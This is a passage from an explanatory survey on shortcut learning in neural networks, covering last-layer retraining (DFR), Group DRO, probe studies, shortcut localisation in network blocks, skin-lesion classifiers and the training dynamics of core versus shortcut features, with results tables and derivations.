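Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For text they used BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on books and Wikipedia. In MultiNLI, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the network detects toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people.

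They compared DFR with Group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test. Group DRO trains the whole network with group labels for every training example and continually gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
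| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting only the last layer came within three points of Group DRO on every dataset and slightly beat it on two. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because groups where the shortcut is right count most toward the average. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) still describes DFR as the best-performing method that retrains the last layer.

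The comparison with Group DRO somewhat favors DFR, which fits its weights to validation examples that Group DRO uses only for choosing settings. On Waterbirds, the validation set has 599 conflicting images and the training set only 240. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, but only 58.0% on CivilComments, barely above standard training. They attribute the loss to the network having already fitted the rare training examples, so that their activations no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group.

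They tested this explanation by withholding the rare groups from the first stage of training and using them only to refit the last layer. On these datasets, the experiment is also the most direct test of whether a network needs conflicting examples to encode the core feature.

| Dataset | Worst group, trained without the rare groups | Worst group, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
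| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

In CivilComments, the withheld groups were toxic comments that mention no demographic group and harmless comments that do. A network trained without them can treat any mention of a demographic group as toxic, and judging by the 8.4%, this one seems to have mostly done so. Its activations still supported 66.5% after the refit. On CelebA, the refitted network matched Group DRO, even though its first stage of training included no blond men and Group DRO used all of them.

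The network had already learned the core feature before the refit. The few hundred balanced images used in the refit are enough to reweight existing features but far too few to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by retraining different amounts of the network on the balanced validation data. Retraining either the last layer or the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

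Training settings also affected the features much less than the answers. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% after standard training and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. The network that scored 24.1%, which had trained with a strong penalty on large weights, reached 88.0% after DFR. Low worst-group accuracy after standard training is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has learned about the core feature.

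### Backgrounds and shapes in ImageNet networks

Researchers designed these benchmarks to contain a strong shortcut or selected them because they already had one. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs also use backgrounds and textures, and Kirichenko and colleagues applied the same method to those networks.

The background experiment used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad categories. A standard ResNet-50 with a new last layer fitted on the original photographs scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The network could evidently recognise many of the objects that it misclassified when the background was misleading. When the background behind an object was changed, the network's answer stayed the same for 87.5% of images. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds raised this to 92.4%. The improvement was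 modest because the original network was already fairly stable.

The texture experiment shows more clearly how much a linear refit can achieve. Shape bias measures how often a network classifies an image by its shape when shape and texture conflict. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has replaced the original textures.

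| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same network, last layer refitted on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same network, last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Trained from scratch on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Trained from scratch on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The refit on stylised images closed about a fifth of the gap between 21.4% and 81.4%. The network therefore encoded some shape information that its original last layer underused, but far less than a network trained from scratch on stylised images. A network's earlier layers seem to need to change too for it to rely mainly on shape.

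A network's shape bias may not show how well it has learned shape features. One network was trained on ordinary and stylised images together, then further on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's, but earlier work had found that it did better when adapted to outline objects in images. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture. The measure is also disputed, since it uses the blended images that Burgert and colleagues criticise for favouring texture.

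### Whether specialised training gives better features

Group DRO and similar methods change how the whole network trains, so they might improve its features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. If a specialised method produces a better representation of the core feature, its advantage should remain after DFR gives every network an equally good last layer.

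On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After DFR, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. The comparison also covered CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite images and chest X-rays, and included two simpler methods that weight examples by the size of their group or class. Group DRO could not be run on the X-rays because it needs group labels for the training data. After DFR, no specialised method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset.

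Other comparisons in the same experiments also indicate that the benefit comes from the last layer. DFR could not improve the best Group DRO networks, apparently because Group DRO had already found a nearly ideal weighting. The exception was the satellite images, where the validation and test images came from later years than the training images. When Group DRO ran for too long, worst-group accuracy often fell sharply, and DFR restored much of the loss. The core feature had stayed in the activations while the last layer shifted its weight towards the shortcut. On CelebA, networks trained without a penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting before DFR and the highest after it.

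Izmailov and colleagues also fitted probes to predict the shortcut instead of the label. Training did not consistently make the shortcut easier to predict from the activations. On CelebA, where the shortcut was the person's gender, many networks' activations became less informative about gender as training went on.

They then compared a wide range of networks, 78 each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. In three of the four datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with average accuracy before it. The best network, a large convolutional model called ConvNeXt, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds with standard training and a refitted last layer. The exception was the X-rays, where the task was to spot a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. DFR often failed to improve those networks, which suggests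 that they were already weighting their features well.

These experiments cover methods that reweight examples, groups or classes. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether methods that encourage a network to learn more varied features, such as remedies for gradient starvation, would do better.

### The same conclusion from a different problem

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, independently reached a similar view using different datasets. They studied domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then handle another kind, such as sketches. This problem has no labelled shortcut, and the network may depend on anything that holds in the training domains but fails in the new one.

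They trained a ResNet-50 on the training domains using standard training, froze it, and fitted a new last layer on data from all the domains, including the test domain. They called this "cheating" because a real system would have no labelled data from the test domain. They always used separate examples for scoring. As an upper reference, they also trained a whole network on all the domains.

Cheating with the last layer alone beat the best existing results by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to cheating with the whole network and sometimes outperformed it, though it fell about five points short in a few domains. The same linear fit did not do well on the original ImageNet features, before any training on the other domains. Standard training on those domains had therefore added useful features, and the large number of activations available to the fit does not fully explain the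 result.

Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that features sufficient for a linear classifier need not correspond to anything meaningful, such as the shape of an animal. Their experiment also shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them without data from the test domain. To find them, they proposed adjusting each domain's activations to a common scale before fitting the last layer. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, this method beat ordinary fitting by about three points in each style. On another collection it was sometimes worse. Both results fall far short of the 10 to 15 points that a fit using the test domain can gain.

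## When is the core feature missing, and what can last-layer retraining not show?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) works only if the activations still contain the core feature. On cars and trucks at *p* = 1, Kirichenko and colleagues' probe did no better than a control network trained without any vehicle images. Researchers later ran several experiments to find what causes this loss.

### Distinctions that the shortcut makes unnecessary

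In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) stacked handwritten digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. One digit always appeared with cars and cats, and the other with trucks and dogs. The digit narrowed the four possible labels to two, so the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal.

Du then tested all combinations of digit and photograph. When a dog appeared with the cars-and-cats digit, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. Du applied DFR and compared the result with a network trained on the photographs alone.

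| Network | Correct label out of four | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network after DFR | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The network kept the distinction that its training required. Dividing the first column by the second gives the accuracy within the right category, such as car against truck. This is about 70% after DFR and 89% for the network trained on photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 70% may overstate what the network learned in training, since the digit-only control of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 61.4% accuracy on cars and trucks.

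Du built these images to make the effect extreme, and notes that it may be harder to observe in practice.

### Labels noisier than the shortcut

The network can also learn the core feature less well when *p* is below 1, if the labels contain mistakes. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) compares two kinds of noise. Core noise is the share of labels that contradict the core feature, for example because of annotator error. Shortcut noise is the share of examples whose shortcut disagrees with the label, or 1 − *p*. Waterbirds has 5% shortcut noise and nominally no core noise, although Hill and colleagues point out that some of its labels are wrong.

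Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network that predicts a number *y*. In training, *y* equals the core signal plus noise of variance *c*², and the shortcut equals *y* plus noise of variance *s*². At test time the shortcut is pure noise. The predictor with the lowest training loss uses both features, and the weight it gives the core feature is

*α* = *s*² / (*c*² + *s*²)

with 1 − *α* on the shortcut. Suppose the network stores this mixture in a single activation, so that a new last layer can only rescale it. Restoring the core signal to full strength means multiplying by 1/*α*, which also multiplies the shortcut's noise. That noise then enters the prediction with weight (1 − *α*)/*α* = *c*²/*s*², and the test error is

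(*c*²/2) × (1 + *c*²/*s*²)

The first factor is the lowest error any predictor can reach. If *c* is half of *s*, the error is 25% above that minimum.

Ye and colleagues proved that this expression is also an upper limit for wider networks after long training when *c* is smaller than *s*. When *c* is larger, they proved that the error is at least 1 + *c*²/(2*s*²) times the minimum, which is three times if *c* is twice *s*. A further term can weaken this bound when the core signal is faint. Standard training therefore preserves the core feature well only if that feature's noise is much smaller than the shortcut's.

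They tested this on image networks that started from ImageNet weights, flipping some labels to create core noise. For each network they fitted a last layer before and after standard training to see whether training had improved the features. On stacked digits and photographs, training improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points when core noise was the smaller of the two kinds of noise, and reduced it by up to 12 points when core noise was much larger. The Waterbirds results below are for the worse of the two backgrounds, so they can't be compared with the four-group figures given earlier.

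| Core noise | ImageNet features, no further training | After standard training | After Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Standard training became harmful at 6% core noise, just above the 5% shortcut noise. On CelebA, 10% core noise only reduced the benefit of training from 2.5 points to 0.5. As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose Freeze then Train, which selects a quarter of the pretrained network's features without using labels, freezes them, and trains the rest.

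Colored MNIST fails this condition because its labels match the digit's colour more often than its shape. At *p* = 1 the shortcut noise is zero, so any labelling mistakes put the core feature at a disadvantage.

### Skin lesions

Medical images also contain shortcuts that nobody designed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to separating malignant from benign lesions in photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A coloured patch appears on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. For validation and testing, Le and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images to fill that empty group.

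| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

With DFR, the network detected many more of the cancers but also gave more false alarms. On images without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The refit mostly made the network more likely to predict "malignant" on these images, as one would expect from fitting on balanced classes after training on data with over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones.

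The refitted network was also more accurate on both classes when a patch was present. A patch does not make a lesion easier to diagnose, so the network was probably still using the patch. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from photographed ones.

A failed refit does not prove that the core feature is missing, because DFR may have had too few labelled images. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC that scored 33.5% on the worst group. DFR lowered that score to 20.6% with 25 labelled images per group and raised it to 73.0% with 200.

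Ahsan and colleagues then left the last layer unchanged and edited its input with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a list of activations from a larger set of units, most of which are inactive for any one image. They switched off the 1% of units most correlated with the patch and passed the rebuilt activations to the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the same 25 images per group. The original last layer must already have given the lesion enough weight to classify most images once the patch signal was gone.

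The method did worse on AlexNet, an older network, where it reached 58.9% on ISIC with 200 images per group, compared with 66.1% for DFR.

### Where in the network the loss happens

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) located the damage by training networks in matched pairs. One network in each pair trained on clean data, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label. The other trained on skewed data, in which the shortcut matched the label in more than 99% of images. The researchers tested both on clean data and divided each into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the sixth.

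To attribute the extra errors to blocks, they built hybrids. Each hybrid shares its early blocks with one twin, while its later blocks train alongside on the other kind of data. Two measures follow, where "error" means the error rate on clean test images:

- Core feature forgetting = error(skewed early blocks, clean later blocks) − error(clean network)
- Shortcut encoding = error(skewed network) − error(clean early blocks, skewed later blocks)

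They divide both by the total gap between the twins and record how much each additional block contributes. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had a 2.1% error rate after clean training on Waterbirds and 18.2% after skewed training. The gap breaks down as follows.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (final layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut encoding | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
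| Core feature forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

Training only the final layer on clean data removes two thirds of the extra errors. Across three datasets and four architectures, that share ranged from 67% to 88%. Most of the remaining errors come from the block just before the final layer, which last-layer retraining cannot change. These final layers were trained on a full clean training set, so retraining on a few hundred images would probably remove fewer of the errors.

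In the encoding row, a final layer trained on skewed data barely relied on the background if the blocks beneath it had been trained on clean data. The final layer gives the shortcut too much weight only after the earlier blocks have made it prominent.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's summary of their results, shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deeper layers mostly forget the core feature. "Shallow" fits best for a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of tiles) trained on images watermarked with a digit, where blocks 2 and 3 account for about 80% of the encoding. In the convolutional networks, blocks 4 and 5 usually contribute most to the encoding.

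If the last block before the output loses part of the core feature, a classifier retrained on earlier activations should work better than one retrained on the last layer's input. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) supports this for data that differ from the training set. On such data, intermediate activations changed less than those feeding the last layer, and classifiers built on intermediate layers sometimes outperformed last-layer retraining.

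### Single neurons

DFR could work by finding the neurons that respond to the core feature and discarding those that respond to the shortcut. In the 2023 skin-lesion networks, it set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Le and colleagues used heat maps to see which part of the image drove each neuron. Some neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded mainly to the patch, and DFR had discarded these. But DFR kept some mixed neurons, which responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when one was present.

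Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a score. For each neuron, they take the image region that most drives it, compute the fraction that overlaps the shortcut, and average this over 50 images. A score of 0 means that none of these regions overlap the shortcut, and a score of 1 means that they all lie entirely within it.

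| Network and data | Worst group, before → after DFR | Average neuron score, before → after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Vision transformer, ISIC | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

DFR raised accuracy sharply, but the neurons it kept still focused on the shortcut about as much as before. It seems to work by combining neurons so that their responses to the shortcut cancel, so it doesn't need to find neurons free of the shortcut. A method that also removed connections in earlier layers reached 73% worst-group accuracy on ISIC with ResNet-18, close to DFR's 71%, but cut the average score from 0.40 to 0.18. Networks with nearly the same worst-group accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their neurons still focus on the shortcut.

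Neurons dedicated to the shortcut were easier to find in the convolutional networks than in the transformers, where each neuron's focus was spread over more of the image. Even in a ResNet-18, the shortcut and core features shared some connections. In the 2025 experiments, removing the connections that encoded the patch raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 45%, but lowered it from 57% to 49% on those without one.

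The score depends on heat maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 may not be accurate enough. An average over neurons also does not account for the size of each neuron's weight.

### The angle between two directions

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can compare the directions for two features without inspecting any neurons. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, did so in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Singh fitted one probe for the label and one for the shortcut, and measured the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

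|cos(*w*_label, *w*_shortcut)|

A value of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular, and a value of 1 means that they lie along the same line.

In one task, models classified the sentiment of short texts, and the shortcut was either capital letters in negative texts or a speaker label at the start. When 99% of training texts carried the capitals shortcut, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and the cosine between the shortcut and label directions stayed above 0.25 in its deeper layers. Probes detected the speaker label almost perfectly, but its cosine was lower and it reduced accuracy less, especially in Gemma, which still scored 84.2%. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the label's, and that its presence in the activations matters much less.

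The made-up Waterbirds network shows that this rule doesn't hold in general. One of its two activations represents the bird and the other represents the background, so the two probes are perpendicular and their cosine is 0. The network still gets every conflicting image wrong, because its last layer gives the background four times the weight of the bird. The angle between the probes doesn't depend on those last-layer weights.

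Singh's data also fit the rule only loosely. In a third task, the shortcut was the number of words two sentences shared. In Llama, this shortcut and the speaker label had about the same cosine, roughly 0.1 to 0.15. But the gap between test texts with and without the shortcut was 30 points for the speaker label, twice the gap for shared words.

A training penalty on alignment improved accuracy when the shortcut was absent in all four combinations of model and task where Singh expected it to help. The reported gain is exactly 10.0 points each time, which is unlikely for separately trained models, so its size deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

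### Why retraining on unbalanced data seemed to help

DFR refits the last layer on balanced groups, and the argument that this reveals a learned core feature depends on that balance. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data had the same imbalance as the training set, which is harder to explain. Hill and colleagues set out to do so in 2025.

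Their first hypothesis was neural collapse, in which long training squeezes the activations of each class towards a single average point. The largest groups would dominate that average and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a fresh fit on them might find a fairer boundary. Three results counted against this idea:

- The spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training.
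- A fresh last layer should in theory approach the boundary with the largest margin, but it had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.
- The smallest margin in a group predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and near zero on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the rare groups relative to the common ones from 5% to 100%, separately in the training data and the held-out data. For a fair comparison, they also gave standard training the held-out examples. Last-layer retraining clearly beat standard training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The worst-group accuracy of retraining also tracked that of a whole network trained at the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

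They trace the earlier gains to indirect balancing, either through held-out sets that were already more balanced or through weighting schemes. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out example by a factor proportional to e^(−*γq*), where *q* is the probability the original network gave the correct label. Misclassified examples, many of them from rare groups, then count for more. Some gains also reflected a weak baseline, because poorly chosen class balancing had damaged the original networks.

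One possible exception is a gain reported in *Complexity Matters* (2024), which found that retraining in toy networks works by lowering the last layer's weight on the shortcut's neurons. The gain came from refitting on the original training data with a heavy penalty on large weights. Hill and colleagues refitted without an explicit penalty, so their experiments do not settle whether the penalty has an effect of its own.

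The size of a retraining gain thus depends largely on how much more balanced the data became, so it is a poor guide to how much the network had learned. But a network can score high on new, balanced images only if its activations contain information about the core feature. Like most researchers in this area, Hill and colleagues assume that standard training put that information there, but their experiments do not test this.

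### What the probe builds and what pretraining supplies

A probe may compute some of the information itself. A large enough nonlinear probe could compute the XOR that Hermann and Lampinen's networks had not computed, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Linear probes can do less of this, but they can still add up many weak cues that the network never used together. This may explain why they could tell coats from dresses using a network trained only on digits.

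Pretraining is a larger problem for the best-known results. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, ImageNet features that had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 93.2% on it, and standard training added less than two points. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2022 that the choice of pretraining greatly affects how well a refit can recover the core feature. Hill and colleagues tested only pretrained networks. On such networks, a successful refit shows that training on the shortcut data did not destroy the core feature, but it does not show that this training taught it.

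Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated their experiments with random starting weights, which separates the two claims. The last column below is calculated from their error rates and the final layer's share of forgetting on Waterbirds.

| Network | Clean training | Skewed training | Skewed training, final layer trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 2.1% error | 18.2% error | about 7% error |
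| VGG-11, pretrained | 2.5% error | 25.3% error | about 10% error |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 7.1% error | 36.7% error | about 17% error |
| VGG-11, from scratch | 4.9% error | 35.2% error | about 16% error |

The networks trained from scratch started with no bird features, yet retraining their final layer on clean data still removed more than 60% of their extra errors. They had therefore learned a good deal about birds from images in which the background almost always predicted the label. But they remained 10 to 11 points worse than their counterparts trained on clean data, compared with 5 to 7 points for the pretrained networks, so pretraining does hide some of the loss of bird features.

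Kirichenko and colleagues' from-scratch experiments on stacked and coloured digits fit this pattern, although the repeat by Vasudeva and colleagues shows that the result can depend on the optimiser.

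## How does the core feature overtake the shortcut during training?

A network can encode the core feature well by the end of training even when the shortcut alone predicts the right label for 95% of its examples (*p* = 0.95). Testing the network only at the end doesn't show when it learned the core feature or when that feature began to determine its answers. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel tracked both features from the first training step, using synthetic data in which they could set each feature's difficulty.

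### Two parities in one input

Each input is a list of entries, each +1 or −1. A parity of degree *k* is the product of *k* chosen entries, so the XOR that Hermann and Lampinen used is a parity of degree 2. Flipping any one of the *k* entries flips the product's sign, so a network that uses only some of them learns nothing about the answer. The work needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree.

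In the main run, the core feature is a parity of degree 10 that always equals the label. The shortcut is a parity of degree 4 over different entries, and it equals the label in 90% of examples (*p* = 0.9). Any other entries are noise. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains with SGD on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising.

Qiu and colleagues measured how often the network's answers matched each feature on balanced inputs, where the two features are unrelated. A network that follows only the shortcut is right half the time on such inputs. To measure how well the network encoded each feature, they also refitted its last layer on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut.

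### Why the shortcut comes first

An untrained hidden unit takes a kind of vote: it becomes active when the weighted sum of the entries is positive. Such a vote correlates slightly with the product of a few entries and much less with the product of many. These small correlations set the size of the first gradient. Write *ξₖ* for the correlation between a majority vote of all *n* entries and the product of *k* of them. In a unit with suitable starting weights, the gradient on a feature's entries exceeds the gradient on noise entries by an amount proportional to

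- (*p* − ½)(*ξ*₃ − *ξ*₅) for the shortcut of degree 4
- ½(*ξ*₉ − *ξ*₁₁) for the core feature of degree 10

For an input with 21 entries and *p* = 0.9, the exact correlations make the shortcut's signal about 16 times as large as the core feature's. For long inputs, this ratio grows roughly as *n*³. The network therefore learns the shortcut before its weights on the core entries have changed much.

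Like the background's weight in the made-up Waterbirds score, the shortcut's output grows until conflicting examples balance agreeing ones. It settles at

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which is 2.20 at *p* = 0.9. At this level, each agreeing example pulls on the weights with strength 1 − *p* and each conflicting example with strength *p*. Agreeing examples make up a fraction *p* of the data and conflicting ones a fraction 1 − *p*, so the total pull towards the core feature is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the shortcut carried no information, every example would pull with strength ½. Learning the shortcut has therefore cut the gradient on the core feature to 4*p*(1 − *p*) of its normal size.

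| *p* | Shortcut's output settles at | Gradient on the core feature, as a share of normal | Learning time, if inversely proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 times |

The measured training times followed a similar curve, barely changing until *p* reached about 0.8 and then rising steeply. Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more because the network learns them sooner and the gradient drops earlier, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. At *p* = 0.99, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly, given an unlimited supply of new examples.

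### Separate neurons for each feature

The network learns the core feature with different neurons from those that learned the shortcut. In the parity network, each hidden neuron's weights show which entries it uses. Some neurons develop large weights on the shortcut's entries early and keep them. Others do not, and gradually build up weight on the core entries. A four-layer network trained on another kind of feature showed the same division, and core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

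Qiu and colleagues also explain why shortcut neurons don't turn into core neurons. If a neuron's weight on each shortcut entry is larger than all its weights on core entries combined, the shortcut entries determine whether it is active. Averaged over the data, no single core entry is correlated with the label, so the neuron's core weights receive no gradient. The proof assumes that the rest of the network already gives every input the same core margin. It implies that a small network could run out of neurons for the core feature.

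The evidence from image networks is weaker than it looks. Unlike an entry in a list, a pixel does not belong to a single feature, so the researchers refitted the last layer twice, once for each feature, and counted the neurons that received a large weight.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | Neurons in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Stacked digits and vehicles | 86 | 81 | 5 |
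| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

They interpret the small overlap as a sign of two separate subnetworks. But the ResNet-50 they used for the first two datasets has 2,048 final activations, so random selections of 135 and 72 would share about five neurons, and selections of 86 and 81 would share about three. The overlap is therefore about what chance would give, and it would be the same if both features were spread across the whole layer and each refit picked a few useful neurons. The mixed neurons that Le and colleagues found in skin-lesion networks are also evidence against a clean split. Tsoy and Konstantinov's block-swapping experiments don't resolve the question, because they don't test whether neurons within a block are separate.

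### When the answers flip

If the two groups of neurons are separate, the network's score is the sum of their outputs, as in the made-up Waterbirds score. Two numbers then describe its state, the core margin *c* and the shortcut margin *s*. The total margin is *c* + *s* on agreeing inputs and *c* − *s* on conflicting ones. In *Complexity Matters* the average loss is then

*L* = −*p* ln σ(*c* + *s*) − (1 − *p*) ln σ(*c* − *s*)

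where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The paper uses this formula to find the best shortcut margin for a given core margin. It does not work out where the answers change, but this follows from the same formula. The best *s* satisfies

*p* / (1 + e^(*c*+*s*)) = (1 − *p*) / (1 + e^(*c*−*s*))

Answers on conflicting inputs change when *c* − *s* passes zero. Putting *s* = *c* into this equation gives e^(2*c*) = (3*p* − 1) / (1 − *p*), so the two margins are equal at

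*c* = ½ ln((3*p* − 1) / (1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.9, this is ½ ln 17 = 1.42. The table shows the loss at *p* = 0.9 as *c* grows from zero, with *s* always at its best value.

| Core margin *c* | Best shortcut margin *s* | Margin on conflicting inputs | Conflicting inputs right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | none | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | −1.34 | none | 0.240 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 | none | 0.168 |
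| 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 | changing | 0.121 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | all | 0.073 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.84 | all | 0.029 |

The network gets every conflicting input wrong before the crossing and every one right just after it. The loss falls smoothly through this point, and by the crossing it has already dropped by nearly two thirds, from 0.325 at the start to 0.121. Someone who tracked only accuracy on conflicting inputs might conclude that the network was learning nothing about the core feature before the crossing.

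A higher *p* delays the crossing because the core margin grows more slowly and must reach a higher value, which is 2.64 at *p* = 0.99. In a real run, *s* would probably lag a little behind its falling best value, which would delay the crossing slightly more.

All the answers in the example change at once because every input has the same core margin. Real inputs have different margins, since some birds are large and sharply lit while others are hidden by leaves. Suppose that margins on conflicting inputs follow a bell curve around the averages in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then the network gets 13% of conflicting inputs right at *c* = 1 and 93% at *c* = 2. With a standard deviation of 1, it gets 28% and 76% right, so accuracy rises more gradually.

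### Does a sudden change in accuracy need a sudden change inside the network?

In the two-margin example, accuracy can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the network. Researchers had already reached this view by studying a related phenomenon, grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later, often in an abrupt jump. In 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reported that networks learning a single parity improve steadily by internal measures during long stretches when the loss barely changes.

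*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime, as on a clock face, and part of its theory also applies to shortcuts. In this theory, the useful internal structure strengthens continuously, and the margins on new examples can change smoothly with it. An example's predicted label changes only when its margin crosses zero, so each example has its own threshold, the strength of the structure at which its label changes. Accuracy jumps when many thresholds lie close together and climbs gradually when they are spread out. How sharp the jump is therefore depends on how much the examples differ, which the standard deviation controls in the shortcut example. Only this argument about thresholds transfers, not the paper's predictions of when the jump occurs, because grokking starts from a memorised training set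 and not from a shortcut.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives two possible explanations for the visible jump in accuracy during grokking. In one, the jump is a delayed sign of slow internal change. In the other, borrowed from physics, the network has two competing states, and the dominant one can switch discontinuously as training reshapes the loss. Both mechanisms produce the same accuracy curve. To tell them apart, the text recommends tracking internal quantities through the jump, building a simple model of them, and testing that model by intervening on the network.

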